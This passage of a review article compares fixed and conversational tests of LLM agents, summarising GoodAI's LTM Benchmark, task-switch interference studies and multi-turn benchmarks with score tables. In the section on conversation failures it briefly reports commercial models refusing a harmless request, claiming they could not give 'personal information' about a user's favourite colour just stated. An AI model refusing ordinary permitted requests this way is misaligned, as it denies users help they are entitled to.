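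A fixed schedule of user messages also keeps one of the main benefits of live conversation. When a single model handles the whole task, its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, become part of the conversation history, so the test doesn't need replies written in advance.

But the agent's questions can't change what a fixed schedule reveals next. The agent will eventually get every piece, so it can still finish the task, but it gains nothing by asking a good question instead of waiting. The schedule also can't include corrections of the agent's errors, so the test doesn't measure how well the agent uses them.

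Turning an old task into a conversation also doesn't remove it from a model's training data. Ganz and colleagues' programming tasks include 45 from HumanEval, and a model that has memorized a solution may need fewer pieces of the task to produce it.

### What defenders of fixed tests must concede

Contamination is the most familiar weakness of fixed questions. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that fixed benchmarks give consistent results but become more vulnerable to contamination as training data grows. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) checks for it directly by having models fill in missing parts of test questions. The models succeeded considerably more often with two public benchmarks than with a private set of questions.

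Giving every system the same text doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* notes that small changes in the format of a prompt can alter how models rank. Giving every model the same ready-made history can also help some and harm others. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last reply in conversations that another model had begun. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies instead of its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when it continued from GPT-5-nano's. In 18 of the 72 combinations, the score differed significantly from the model's score with its own history, whereas chance alone would produce about four such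 differences.

Fixed tests can also predict users' preferences poorly. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) calls the speed of fixed tests invaluable to developers and notes that some text benchmarks agree well with interactive results. For models that process speech, however, a combination of benchmarks explained only about 30% of the variation in users' preferences between pairs of models.

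A very precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a fixed test with 3,000 questions consistently overstates success in conversation by b points, while a test with 33 independent conversations has no such bias. The fixed test's typical error is √(b² + 0.84²) points, and the conversation test's is 8.0 points, so the fixed test is the better guide only if b is below about 7.9. If b is 10, adding more questions to the fixed test barely reduces its error.

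This calculation is about predicting one system's success. In a choice between two systems, a bias of 10 points does no harm if it affects both equally, but unequal losses matter, such as 2 points in conversation for one system and 20 for the other. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether systems lose similar amounts in conversation.

### What would change each side's mind

The case for fixed tests would be weaker if systems ranked differently when the same tasks were moved into live conversation, the difference was too large to be noise, and the new ranking matched how the systems perform with real users. A lower average score would not be enough, because a harder fixed test could also produce one. A different ranking under one simulated user would not be enough either, because UserProxyBench shows how much a single agent's score can depend on the choice of simulated user.

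If a fixed schedule ranks systems in the same order as conversations with real people, with similar performance gaps, supporters of interactive tests should reconsider. The comparison would have to include tasks in which the agent needs to ask questions and recover from its errors, since a schedule is most likely to fail on those. If the schedule predicted the results even there, a simulated user would add expense and variation without improving the choice between systems.

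## An experiment that interleaved eleven kinds of task

The claim that multi-task conversations expose gaps rests mainly on the LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark, which puts all its tasks into one long conversation. GoodAI, a company that develops agents with long-term memory, built the test for its own use. Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark* how they kept trying different agent designs and could not tell which was better.

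These results come from the version Castillo-Bolado and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. All the models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now obsolete. The models' scores matter for the argument about interleaving, but they don't show how well a current agent would do.

### How the scheduler mixes the tasks

Each test is a series of messages with waits between them. A wait can last for a certain amount of time or until the conversation reaches a certain position in the test's memory span, the stretch of conversation over which the test's information is spread. In the Name List test, for example, the user gives five different names in separate messages and then asks for all of them in a sixth. The messages are spaced 18% of the span apart, which is 360 tokens for a span of 2,000 tokens and 90,000 for a span of 500,000.

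A program called the scheduler decides which test sends the next message:

1. The current test continues until it ends or yields, which means that it has reached a wait.
2. The scheduler then resumes a waiting test whose wait is over.
3. If there is none, it starts a new test, provided that the new one would not interfere with a test already under way.
4. If it can't start one either, it ends a wait artificially. It moves the clock forward if a test is waiting for time to pass, and otherwise it sends filler until enough tokens have gone by.

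Suppose the Name List test sends its first name and yields. No other test is waiting, so the scheduler starts the Shopping List test, which sends a request to add two carrots and also yields. If fewer than 360 tokens have passed, the scheduler starts a third test. Once 360 have passed, sending the second name takes priority over starting a new test. Each test therefore distracts the agent from the others, and the scheduler needs filler only when no test can proceed.

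The filler is a list of trivia questions with their answers, and the agent has to copy out the answers. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues chose this because agents tended to disengage when the tester simply talked at them. For plain language models, the software saves money by not requesting these replies. It writes the expected answers into the history itself, so at long spans much of the text presented as the model's replies came from the software.

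The conversation also opens with a message that announces a memory benchmark and asks for extremely brief answers, which few users would do.

### Eleven scenarios

| Scenario | What happens | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | The user names a favourite colour three times | Give the latest one |
| Name List | The user gives five names in turn | List all five |
| Jokes | The user tells four jokes at different times | Identify the one from, say, two hours ago |
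| Locations Directions | The user places six locations, each relative to the last | Give directions from the first to the last |
| Quotes | The user asks for a quotation to appear in a later reply, such as the third | Add it to that reply and no other |
| Trigger Response | The user sets a fixed answer to a certain phrase | Give that answer each time |
| Sally-Anne | Characters on television move objects, sometimes unseen by others | Say where a character will look |
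| Spy Meeting | Three people send coded messages | Work out the time, the place and what to bring |
| Shopping List | The user changes a list six times | Give the final list |
| ChapterBreak | The user supplies up to ten chapters of a story | Pick the real next chapter from six openings |
| Restaurant | The agent plays a customer while the waiter makes mistakes | React correctly at five points |

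In the Shopping List test, each change adds or removes one to three of a single item. Suppose the user adds two carrots, three eggs and two steaks, removes one carrot and all the eggs, then adds another steak. The correct list is one carrot and three steaks. The agent must give the list in JSON, a standard data format, so that a program can read it. An answer the program can't read scores zero. Otherwise the score is an average of three parts, for the number of items, their correctness and whether the agent invented any.

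An agent can make this task much easier by repeating the whole list after every change, because it then needs only its latest list to answer the final question. GoodAI's blog post *LTM Benchmark* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did this in an earlier version of the test.

Name List also gives partial credit. The score is the number of correct names divided by the larger of the number expected and the number given. An agent that lists all five names and adds two from an earlier test gets 5/7, or about 0.7.

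The Restaurant test is the only one in which the user's next message depends on the agent's reply. The waiter presents a menu and asks for a drink order, then for a meal order. The chosen dish is unavailable, so the agent must order another. The waiter then brings the wrong dish, and the agent must point this out. To apologize, the waiter offers a second drink and asks what the agent was having. Each correct reaction earns 0.2 points, but the test ends at the first mistake. An agent that accepts the wrong dish scores 0.6, even if it would have remembered its drink.

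GPT-4 turbo converts the agent's replies into structured data, such as whether an order is on the menu. Ordinary code then selects the waiter's next line.

The other ten scenarios follow scripts, with small adjustments such as working out how long ago a joke was told. The agent's replies stay in the history and affect how much filler the scheduler sends, but they don't change what the user wants or says. The LTM Benchmark therefore provides evidence mainly about mixing tasks, and very little about users who react.

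### The same tasks alone and mixed

Each run has three tests from each scenario, 33 in all. The score for a scenario is the average of its three test scores, so the maximum total is 11 points. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran nine plain language models and six agents with memory systems at spans of 2,000, 32,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. They also ran each test on its own, with no other tasks or filler in between. The test content was the same in every condition. The runs cost about $7,200 in total, so they ran most conditions only once.

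To measure the effect of interleaving, the researchers compared the isolated tests with the 2,000-token run, where the agent has little extra text to read. They left ChapterBreak out of that run because it does not fit into 2,000 tokens. The interleaved score is therefore out of 10, while the isolated score is out of 11.

Removing ChapterBreak from an isolated score lowers it by between 0 and 1. Whatever the exact reduction, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o did worse when the tasks were mixed. Llama 3 70B fell from between 7.2 and 8.2 to 1.9, and GPT-4o fell from between 6.6 and 7.6 to 5.9. Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-3.5 turbo improved. Claude 3 Opus scored between 7.3 and 8.3 in isolation and 7.8 with the tasks interleaved, so the totals don't show whether it got better or worse.

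The appendix lists the result of every test, which settles the matter for all but one model.

| Model | Isolated, out of 11 | Isolated without ChapterBreak, out of 10 | Interleaved, out of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.9 | −6.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 6.8 to 7.8 | 5.6 | −1.2 to −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.9 | −1.4 |
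| GPT-4 turbo | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.6 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | +0.7 |

Claude failed all three ChapterBreak tests in isolation, so leaving them out takes no points from it, and its score really did fall. GPT-4o-mini's score remains a range because its listed results add up to more than its published total. This may be because the total includes a second run.

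Many of these changes are small compared with the noise. The published spread is the standard deviation of 1,000 totals, each made by drawing one of the three results for every scenario. The actual score averages all three, so its standard error is about 0.7 times that spread. The changes in the table therefore have standard errors between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The drops for Llama and Mixtral 8x7B are far larger than that, but those for Claude and Gemini are well within the noise, as are both improvements.

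GPT-4 turbo's fall of 1.3 points may be less certain than its standard error of 0.5 suggests. The standard error is small because the model's three results agreed in most scenarios, which can easily happen by luck with only three results. However, all five of the stronger commercial models lost points, which would be a mild coincidence if mixing tasks made no difference.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also reported on their conference slides that the average for eleven agents fell from 7.87 to 6.07. This group excludes GPT-3.5 turbo and the three plain open models. ChapterBreak accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 1.8-point drop, so 1.5 points is a fairer estimate for this group.

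### Which scenarios account for the losses

Claude's average score was the same in isolated and interleaved tests for nine of the ten scenarios, and fell only in Restaurant. It reacted correctly throughout all three isolated Restaurant tests, but got no further than ordering a drink in two of the three interleaved ones. Claude tended to add stage directions to its replies, such as a disappointed look at the menu, which caused it trouble in this scenario.

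GPT-4o lost one point of the 1.4 on Spy Meeting. It solved all three tests in isolation but scored zero on all three when they were interleaved in the short run. Every other agent that used an OpenAI model also scored zero there. Interleaving alone can't explain this, because GPT-4 turbo averaged 0.8 on the same three tests when they were mixed with other tasks over 120,000 tokens. Something specific to the short run seems to have caused the zeros.

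GPT-4 turbo also lost a full point on Spy Meeting, but it gained a full point on Quotes, where it failed every isolated test and passed every interleaved one.

The Restaurant task is better evidence that interleaving lowers scores. GPT-4 turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini all got full marks in the three isolated tests and 0.6 in each of the three interleaved ones. A score of 0.6 means the agent ordered correctly each time and then failed to object to the wrong dish. GPT-4o kept its full marks at 2,000 tokens but dropped to 0.6 in all three tests at 32,000. In a longer run, it thanked the waiter for a stir-fry it had not ordered and said the dish looked delicious. The dish arrives directly after the order in the isolated test, but other tasks come between them in the interleaved one.

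### Why the open models collapsed

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues attribute the largest drops to the conversational format, which they consider harder for open models than short, clean prompts. But Llama's context window held only 8,000 tokens, so the conversation may have become too long for it.

The order of Llama's results fits this suspicion. At 2,000 tokens, it earned 5.2 of 10 possible points on the first test from each scenario, but only 0.2 on the second and third.

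But an overfull window shouldn't have this effect. The slides show that plain models received the history with the oldest part cut off. Rosa (2024), a co-author of the paper, wrote about the previous version that the information an agent needs never lies further back than the memory span. At a span of 2,000 tokens, the last 8,000 tokens should have contained everything Llama needed.

In the later tests, Llama got points only for the start of Restaurant, where the greeting, the menu and the question about drinks arrive in a single message. A model that could see little before the user's latest message would do about as well. The cause could be faulty truncation, or Llama could be making poor use of its history once the window is nearly full. The published results don't show which.

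Llama scored 6.9 on the same interleaved tests when GoodAI's memory system selected what the model read. It could therefore follow several tasks at once if its input was short, so interleaving alone was not the cause.

Mixtral 8x7B's drop in score, by contrast, is probably a real effect of the mixed format. It earned 2.1 points on the first test from each scenario, against 4.3 on the same tests in isolation, and its context window of 32,000 tokens was unlikely to be full that early in the conversation.

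At 32,000 tokens, all the open models and GPT-3.5 turbo scored close to zero. The span was longer than the context windows of Llama and GPT-3.5 turbo, which explains much of their low scores. Mixtral 8x22B fell from 5.6 to 0.0 even though its window of 65,536 tokens could hold the span twice. In one Restaurant test, Mixtral invented an entire conversation between waiter and customer in its first reply, when it only had to confirm that it understood.

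The commercial models with large context windows also lost points as the span grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. From 32,000 to 120,000, however, all five scored slightly higher, despite almost four times as much text between the relevant messages. Scores fell sharply when the text no longer fitted in the window. GPT-4 turbo, with a window of 128,000 tokens, went from 5.8 at a span of 120,000 to 1.0 at 500,000.

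### Agents with a memory system

A memory system stores the conversation outside the model and adds only selected parts to its input. In GoodAI's version, the model writes several search queries for each user message, and the system retrieves matching passages from earlier in the conversation. The model also keeps a scratchpad that is always part of its input, which suits changing information such as the shopping list. GoodAI limited agents with this memory system to 16,384 tokens of input, or 8,000 with Llama.

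| Agent | 2,000 | 32,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with memory | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with memory | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with memory | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
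| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues conclude that models with short context windows and a memory system do at least as well as models with longer windows. This is true mainly when the conversation no longer fits into the plain model's window. At 500,000 tokens, memory helped all four models. At 32,000 and 120,000 tokens, Claude did 1.7 points better without it. Gemini, whose window held a million tokens, beat every memory agent at every span from 32,000 tokens up.

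One scenario, Jokes, also favours the memory agents by design. Plain models can solve it only by luck, because the test doesn't show them when each message arrived, whereas GoodAI's system records the time. In isolation, all four of GoodAI's agents identified every joke, while only Claude among the nine plain models got one right. Jokes accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 points that the memory system added to GPT-4 turbo's isolated score.

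The researchers tested two other memory systems with GPT-4o-mini. In MemGPT, the model decides when to store or look up information. MemoryBank stores conversations with summaries and lets old memories fade, in imitation of human forgetting. GoodAI's system beat both in every condition, and at 32,000 tokens it scored 4.7, against 2.3 and 2.0. But it had an advantage over the other two, because GoodAI had developed it with the help of this benchmark. GoodAI's *A Standardization Release* describes the test's main purpose as measuring the company's own progress.

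### What went wrong in the conversations

Some failures had little to do with mixing tasks. In Quotes, the most common mistake was miscounting the replies by one, so the quotation came one reply too early or too late. Commercial models also refused harmless requests. When a user asked what their favourite colour was, some models said they could not provide personal information, although the user had just told them the answer.

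Other failures arose because the agent's earlier replies stayed in the conversation and models copied the form of their first answers. A model that wrote out the whole shopping list after the first change usually kept doing so and passed all three tests, while one that began with a reluctant answer tended to keep giving reluctant answers.

Agents also confused the three tests from the same scenario. Before each repetition, the user tells the agent to disregard the previous one, but the old information remains in the history. In one Spy Meeting test, Gemini reported five meetings when there was only one. Memory agents sometimes retrieved the instruction to forget along with the current information, and then said they didn't know the answer.

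Two earlier versions of the benchmark both interleaved the tasks, but GoodAI erased the agent's memory before each repetition in the first and only told the agent to forget in the second. GoodAI reports that two memory agents scored much lower on Shopping List and Name List in the second version, although the only other change to those tests was their specific content. Repeating a scenario in the same conversation can therefore lower scores even when the amount of interleaving stays the same.

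The clearest example of one task disrupting another also comes from the second version. Claude 3 Opus answered shopping-list messages while still playing the restaurant customer, a mistake that no single-task test could have produced. GoodAI interpreted its worse performance as a deliberate attempt to seem human.

### Grading errors

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grading sometimes failed, mostly in the Restaurant test, and that they corrected some scores by hand. GPT-4 turbo sometimes treated a question about a dish as an order, or counted a second mention of a dish as a new order. If it wrongly failed an agent, the test ended before the later stages. The researchers then used the agent's other runs of the same test to estimate how it would have done, and awarded extra points accordingly.

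In Jokes, the grading model accepted some answers that referred to the wrong joke. The program that grades Spy Meeting looks for particular keywords and can reject a correct interpretation that uses different words. In Locations Directions, agents get full marks for repeating the user's directions almost word for word, which requires memory but no spatial reasoning.

Readers can check the corrections because the published files contain both the original and the adjusted marks. But the corrections affect the central comparison, because the Restaurant task accounts for all of Claude's loss and part of GPT-4 turbo's.

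### The missing control

Even with perfect grading, the isolated and interleaved conditions would differ in more than the mixing of tasks, because the interleaved conversation is also longer and contains leftovers from earlier tests of the same scenario. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 newer models and found that they still became less reliable as their input grew. Chroma did not interleave tasks, so its results don't show how interleaving affects those models.

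As in the example of the shopping list and the train, the necessary control would run each test in its own conversation, with filler replacing the other tasks. GoodAI's scheduler can already send such filler.

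## How much of the drop comes from mixing tasks

An agent may do worse after a change of task because of the other task, the extra text or the conversational format. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 problems and questions word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics even when the filler was only spaces. The conversational format also affected results in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), where adding a few turns of conversation lowered scores on reasoning tasks and merging the user's requirements into one message raised them.

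A fair test of mixing would therefore ask the same target question after two histories, one from the same task and one from a different task. Both should have the same number of tokens and turns, and any information the agent needs should be equally far from the question. Both should also call for the same form of reply. A third history of neutral text is useful because exchanges from the same task can act as worked examples. If S, D and N are the scores after the same task, a different task and neutral text, then

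S − D = (S − N) + (N − D).

The first bracket measures how much the examples helped. The second measures how much the other task hurt, and only this is interference in the ordinary sense.

### A question after an unrelated task

Gupta and colleagues made the first formal study of task switches. Besides accuracy, they measured how far a history moves a model away from its original answer. Let u be the target question, h the history, and r* the answer the model gives to u with no history. The model's sensitivity to the switch is

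τ = E[log(P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h))].

P is the probability that the model assigns to r*, and E is the average over questions and histories. If the history makes no difference, τ is zero. If it cuts the probability of the original answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the logarithm for that question is about 1.4. Testers can calculate τ without knowing the right answer, but they need the model's probabilities, which were unavailable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

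A high τ does not mean that the switch did harm. The highest value in the main results, 31.5, came from Llama 2 7B when the history and the target were both algebra, so there was no switch, and accuracy barely changed. A history can make the original wording of an answer very unlikely even when the model still chooses the same option.

The accuracy results are easier to interpret. For algebra, the table shows the average change in accuracy after six turns of history, compared with each model's score without history.

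| Model | Correct without history, out of 99 | After algebra | After film reviews | After news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | +16.2% | +1.8% | −10.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58 | +0.3% | −9.2% | −7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | −1.4% | −13.1% | −19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | +32.9% | +12.2% | −22.6% |

Mistral and GPT-4 each lose between four and five questions after summaries, though Mistral's loss looks three times as large. Mistral started with only 21 correct answers, and guessing among four options would give about 25, so neither its losses nor its gains mean much. Even for GPT-4, a loss of four questions with no gains would happen by chance about one time in eight. An appendix table for the same six-turn setting shows no change for GPT-4 after summaries, perhaps because it uses a different draw of examples.

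The tests with sentiment classification as the target used over a thousand film reviews, so the results were far less noisy. Accuracy stayed within 3% of the score without history in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and unrelated task. The exception was Llama, which lost 5.3% after algebra. That loss is too large and consistent to be noise, so switching tasks can reduce accuracy, but on this evidence it usually has very little effect.

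Gupta and colleagues also gave Llama and Mistral histories of random conversation, to test whether any unrelated text would have the same effect. They conclude that the losses came mainly from the change of task. But the random histories also changed both models' algebra scores, Llama's more than Mistral's, so that conclusion is in doubt for algebra, the target task with the largest losses.

*Multimodal Task Interference*, a 2026 study of models that handle images, adds the same-task control. It reports the relative difference, 100 × (D − S)/S, for four models and six tasks. After three exchanges about text, the models scored 16% to 40% lower on image tasks than after three exchanges from the same image task. When they switched from images to text, the changes ranged from a 0.3% gain to a 5.7% loss. When both tasks used text or both used images, the loss varied greatly by model, averaging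 1% for Qwen3-VL and 20.5% for Gemma-3n.

The multimodal study has no neutral history, so its measure combines harm from the other task with the loss of helpful examples. In Gupta and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 did slightly better at algebra after film reviews than with no history, so the reviews did no visible harm. But it did much better after algebra examples, and the multimodal study's formula would count the difference between the two histories as 12% interference. The multimodal study also matched the number of exchanges rather than tokens, and an exchange with an image can be much longer than one without.

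In both studies, the last message contained everything the model needed, so it could have ignored the history. When a user returns to a half-finished task, the agent's job is harder because it must use one part of the conversation and ignore the rest.

### Equal length, different content

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this kind of selection with the length held constant. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even in a text of 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements about the codes of various things, accuracy dropped to 11–21%.

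Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a second code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across five models was 97% to 100% when no statement did this, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Statements that gave codes for other things lowered accuracy only slightly.

Liu disputes the claim that length alone is harmful, partly because long runs of spaces are an unusual kind of filler. Adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on general-knowledge questions by less than 2 points, while the same amount of whitespace lowered it by 23. However, Du and colleagues also used ordinary essays as filler and still found large losses. Liu's main task only requires finding a number, and the models tested have at most 3 billion parameters. Length may matter more when a model has to reason with what it finds.

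*The Right Source Is Not Enough* (Song, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in two models that take speech as input. Each model received three recordings and answered a question about one of them. In the neutral condition, the other two recordings contained none of the answer options. In the competing condition, they supported wrong options. The researchers kept the number of turns the same and matched the replacement recordings in word count and duration. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7% for MOSS-Audio and from 48.2% to 39.7% for MiMo-Audio.

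The wrong answers also depended on what was in the history. In a second experiment with nine recordings, each additional recording that supported a particular wrong option made the model more likely to choose that option, and had almost no effect on the other wrong options. General confusion from a long history would not produce this pattern.

If these results hold for mixed conversations, the risk depends on how similar the tasks are. A model could more easily confuse items from three successive shopping lists, as in the LTM Benchmark, than mistake something in a film review for the answer to an algebra problem.

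### Unfinished tasks

*Switch-SWE* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of mixing tasks. It tests coding agents on a programming task, either in an uninterrupted session or in one that also contains stages of four other unfinished tasks from the same software project. The main task has the same requirements and the same checking program in both sessions. Each task has its own workspace, so changes to one task's files can't spoil another's. All seven agents solved fewer tasks in the mixed sessions, by 6 to 15 percentage points and by 11.5 on average.

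These losses are much larger than most of those for sentiment classification. They fit the idea that similar tasks interfere more, since all five tasks concern the same project. But the stages from four other tasks also make the sessions longer. Unless the uninterrupted sessions contain as much other material, some of the 11.5-point loss is due to length.

The same difficulty arises with SCALE-QA, a test of 3,000 multiple-choice questions that Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reconstructing the Right Episode*. The answer to each question depends on something said earlier in a long thread about many subjects. In one case, an organisation requires new projects to run on a single consumer graphics card or processor and prohibits large models. When the user later asks which language model to choose, the right answer is FastText, a very small one. The wrong options include larger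 models that would be sensible without these rules.

GPT-4o-mini answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in threads of 16,000 tokens and 29.8% in threads of 128,000. Random guessing would give 25%, but the wrong options are so plausible that models do worse than chance when they can't see the thread. Without it, Gemma 2 9B got 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 18%. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably still making some use of the long threads.

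None of the experiments separates length from the amount of unrelated material. Most of each thread consists of the short conversations behind other test questions, and public chat logs fill the remaining space. At 128,000 tokens, the 3,000 questions fit into four threads, so each thread has about 750 of these conversations. At 16,000 tokens, the same packing rule fits about 100 in each thread. Threads that are eight times as long therefore contain more than seven times as many competing tasks.

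The thread also includes the model's own answers to earlier questions. In a separate run without them, GPT-4o-mini got 49% of 100 questions right with about 98,000 tokens of input. The two samples differ, but 49% is almost four standard errors above 29.8%, so the earlier answers probably account for a good part of the decline.

Newer models did much better. On a sample of 400 questions, DeepSeek R1 scored 81.2% at 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.2% at about a million. Even those models are old by now, so GPT-4o-mini's steep drop is a poor guide to how current agents perform.

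Whatever caused the decline, SCALE-QA found it using fixed threads and questions, so detecting losses in a multi-task conversation does not require a simulated user.

A fixed test is less suitable when the timing of a message depends on what the agent is doing. In Joi-Bench-Task, He and colleagues tested five commercial voice agents, and the tools for the five initial requests took between 5 and 60 seconds to finish. The agents were less likely to call every tool correctly on the first attempt when they had several requests than when they had one. For Gemini 3.8 Live, the rate fell from 96.7% to 81.3%. Five independent calls that each succeed 96.7% of the time would all succeed in 84% of cases, so the larger number of calls explains most of that fall. It does not explain the fall for GPT Realtime 1.5, from 100% to 63.8%.

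When the user made no changes, the agents reported all five results in 80% of cases on average. This fell to 68% when the user asked to hear one result first, 74% when the user withdrew a request and 59% when the user added one. Withdrawing a request left four results to report and adding one made six, which again affects the comparison. If each result had the same independent chance of reaching the user, a rate of 80% for five would imply about 84% for four and 77% for six. The agents did worse than that in both cases.

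Each agent had only 20 cases per condition. The requests in each case were related, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle a sudden move to an unrelated task.

Joi-Bench-Task also compares two kinds of interruption. While the agent was reading out a report of five items, the user either asked it to pause or asked a follow-up question. The agents resumed the report in 74% of cases after a pause but in only 49% after a question, although every agent answered the question. The second task seems to have displaced the first. Another possible reason, which He and colleagues suggest, is that a request to pause makes it clearer that the user wants to hear the rest.

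### How tasks interfere

One likely mechanism is that a model carries over old information after the subject changes. Sinha and colleagues at Netflix measured this in their test of joined conversations using the over-carry rate, the share of subject changes at which a model still marked at least one earlier turn as relevant.

A model that never marked a turn would get the best possible score, zero, so the researchers also measured how well models recognised a change of subject. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every change and raises no false alarms.

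| Model | F1 for changes, question answering | Over-carry, question answering | Over-carry, casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 45% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 11% |
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 31% |

Llama sometimes reported a change of subject but still listed turns from the old one. Phi-4 rarely carried anything over in question answering, but its low F1 score suggests that it often detected a new subject where there was none. Most models also detected changes less reliably the later they came in the conversation. A phrase such as "switching gears" helped, reducing o3's over-carry rate in casual chat from 31% to 18%.

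The models also wrote answers, but the researchers did not score them, so a high over-carry rate does not prove that the task went wrong. A model can list an old turn as relevant and then not use it.

Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence that old information gets into answers. They blocked the later half of each speech model's layers, its successive stages of processing, from accessing the irrelevant recording. In 2,048 tests with free answers, the block reduced the number of times MOSS-Audio gave the value from that recording from 151 to 2. With multiple-choice answers, the number fell only from 175 to 124, because the earlier layers had already passed the wrong value to the part of the model that compares the options. In other experiments, the models could still represent which recording the question was about, so forgetting the subject is not enough to explain the mistakes.

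A model may also imitate its earlier replies, which can lower its score even when it has understood the question. In the multimodal study, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to simple questions about images averaged 1.69 words after similar questions and 3.69 words after multiple-choice mathematics. One reply changed from "yes" to "Yes, the leaves are large," but the scoring program was designed for the short form. Some of the drop from text to images therefore comes from how answers are marked, and few users would mind the longer replies. Gupta and colleagues also found that some models failed more often to give their answer in the required format after a switch.

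Imitating earlier answers can also help. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4's score for answering questions about tweets rose by 26% after a history of film reviews. The one-word answers in that history probably encouraged short replies, which suited the tweet questions too.

The last mechanism affects agents with a memory system. Feng and colleagues define an episode as the consecutive turns that together settle a later decision, such as a rule and the exception that follows it. In one of their examples, an ordinary retrieval system found text on the right subject but missed the neighbouring licence clause that determined the answer.

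GPT-4o-mini read roughly 1,000 to 1,300 tokens under each of several methods for selecting text. Its accuracy was 26% when the system retrieved the five best-matching passages, 43% with longer passages of fixed size, 56% when the system divided the thread where the subject seemed to change, and 74% when it also searched summaries of the episodes. Since the amount of text was similar throughout, the improvement came from choosing better passages.

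This explanation fits memory systems better than models that read the whole thread. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.8% even though its input contained every relevant turn. Feng and colleagues believe it failed to connect the turns that belonged together, but competition from similar conversations and the influence of its own earlier answers could produce the same score.

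## What happens when a request is revealed or changed over several turns

An agent with a single task can still go wrong if the user gives the details a few at a time or changes them later. Researchers call a request underspecified when it lacks details the agent needs. For Lost in Conversation, the best-known experiment on such requests, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split tasks from existing benchmarks into several messages (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026).

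### One request in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, illustrate the method with a problem from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split this problem into five pieces:

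1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

An agent that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours. It must then give up that answer when it learns about the melting.

A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They discarded an instruction if putting all its pieces into one message lowered the score by more than a fifth. They then compared three conditions: in the full condition, the agent receives the original request; in the concatenated condition, it receives all the pieces as a list in one message; and in the split condition, it receives them over several turns. A difference between the full and concatenated scores shows the effect of rewording, and a difference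 between the concatenated and split scores shows the effect of spreading the request over a conversation.

In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the whole instruction, chooses the piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it lightly, so an agent that asks a good question usually gets the relevant piece. The agent isn't told in advance that more details will follow. Whenever it offers an answer, the software scores it, and the best answer counts. This should favour the split condition, where an agent can attempt the snowball problem five times, compared with only once in the other conditions.

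### A 25-point drop and a 39% drop

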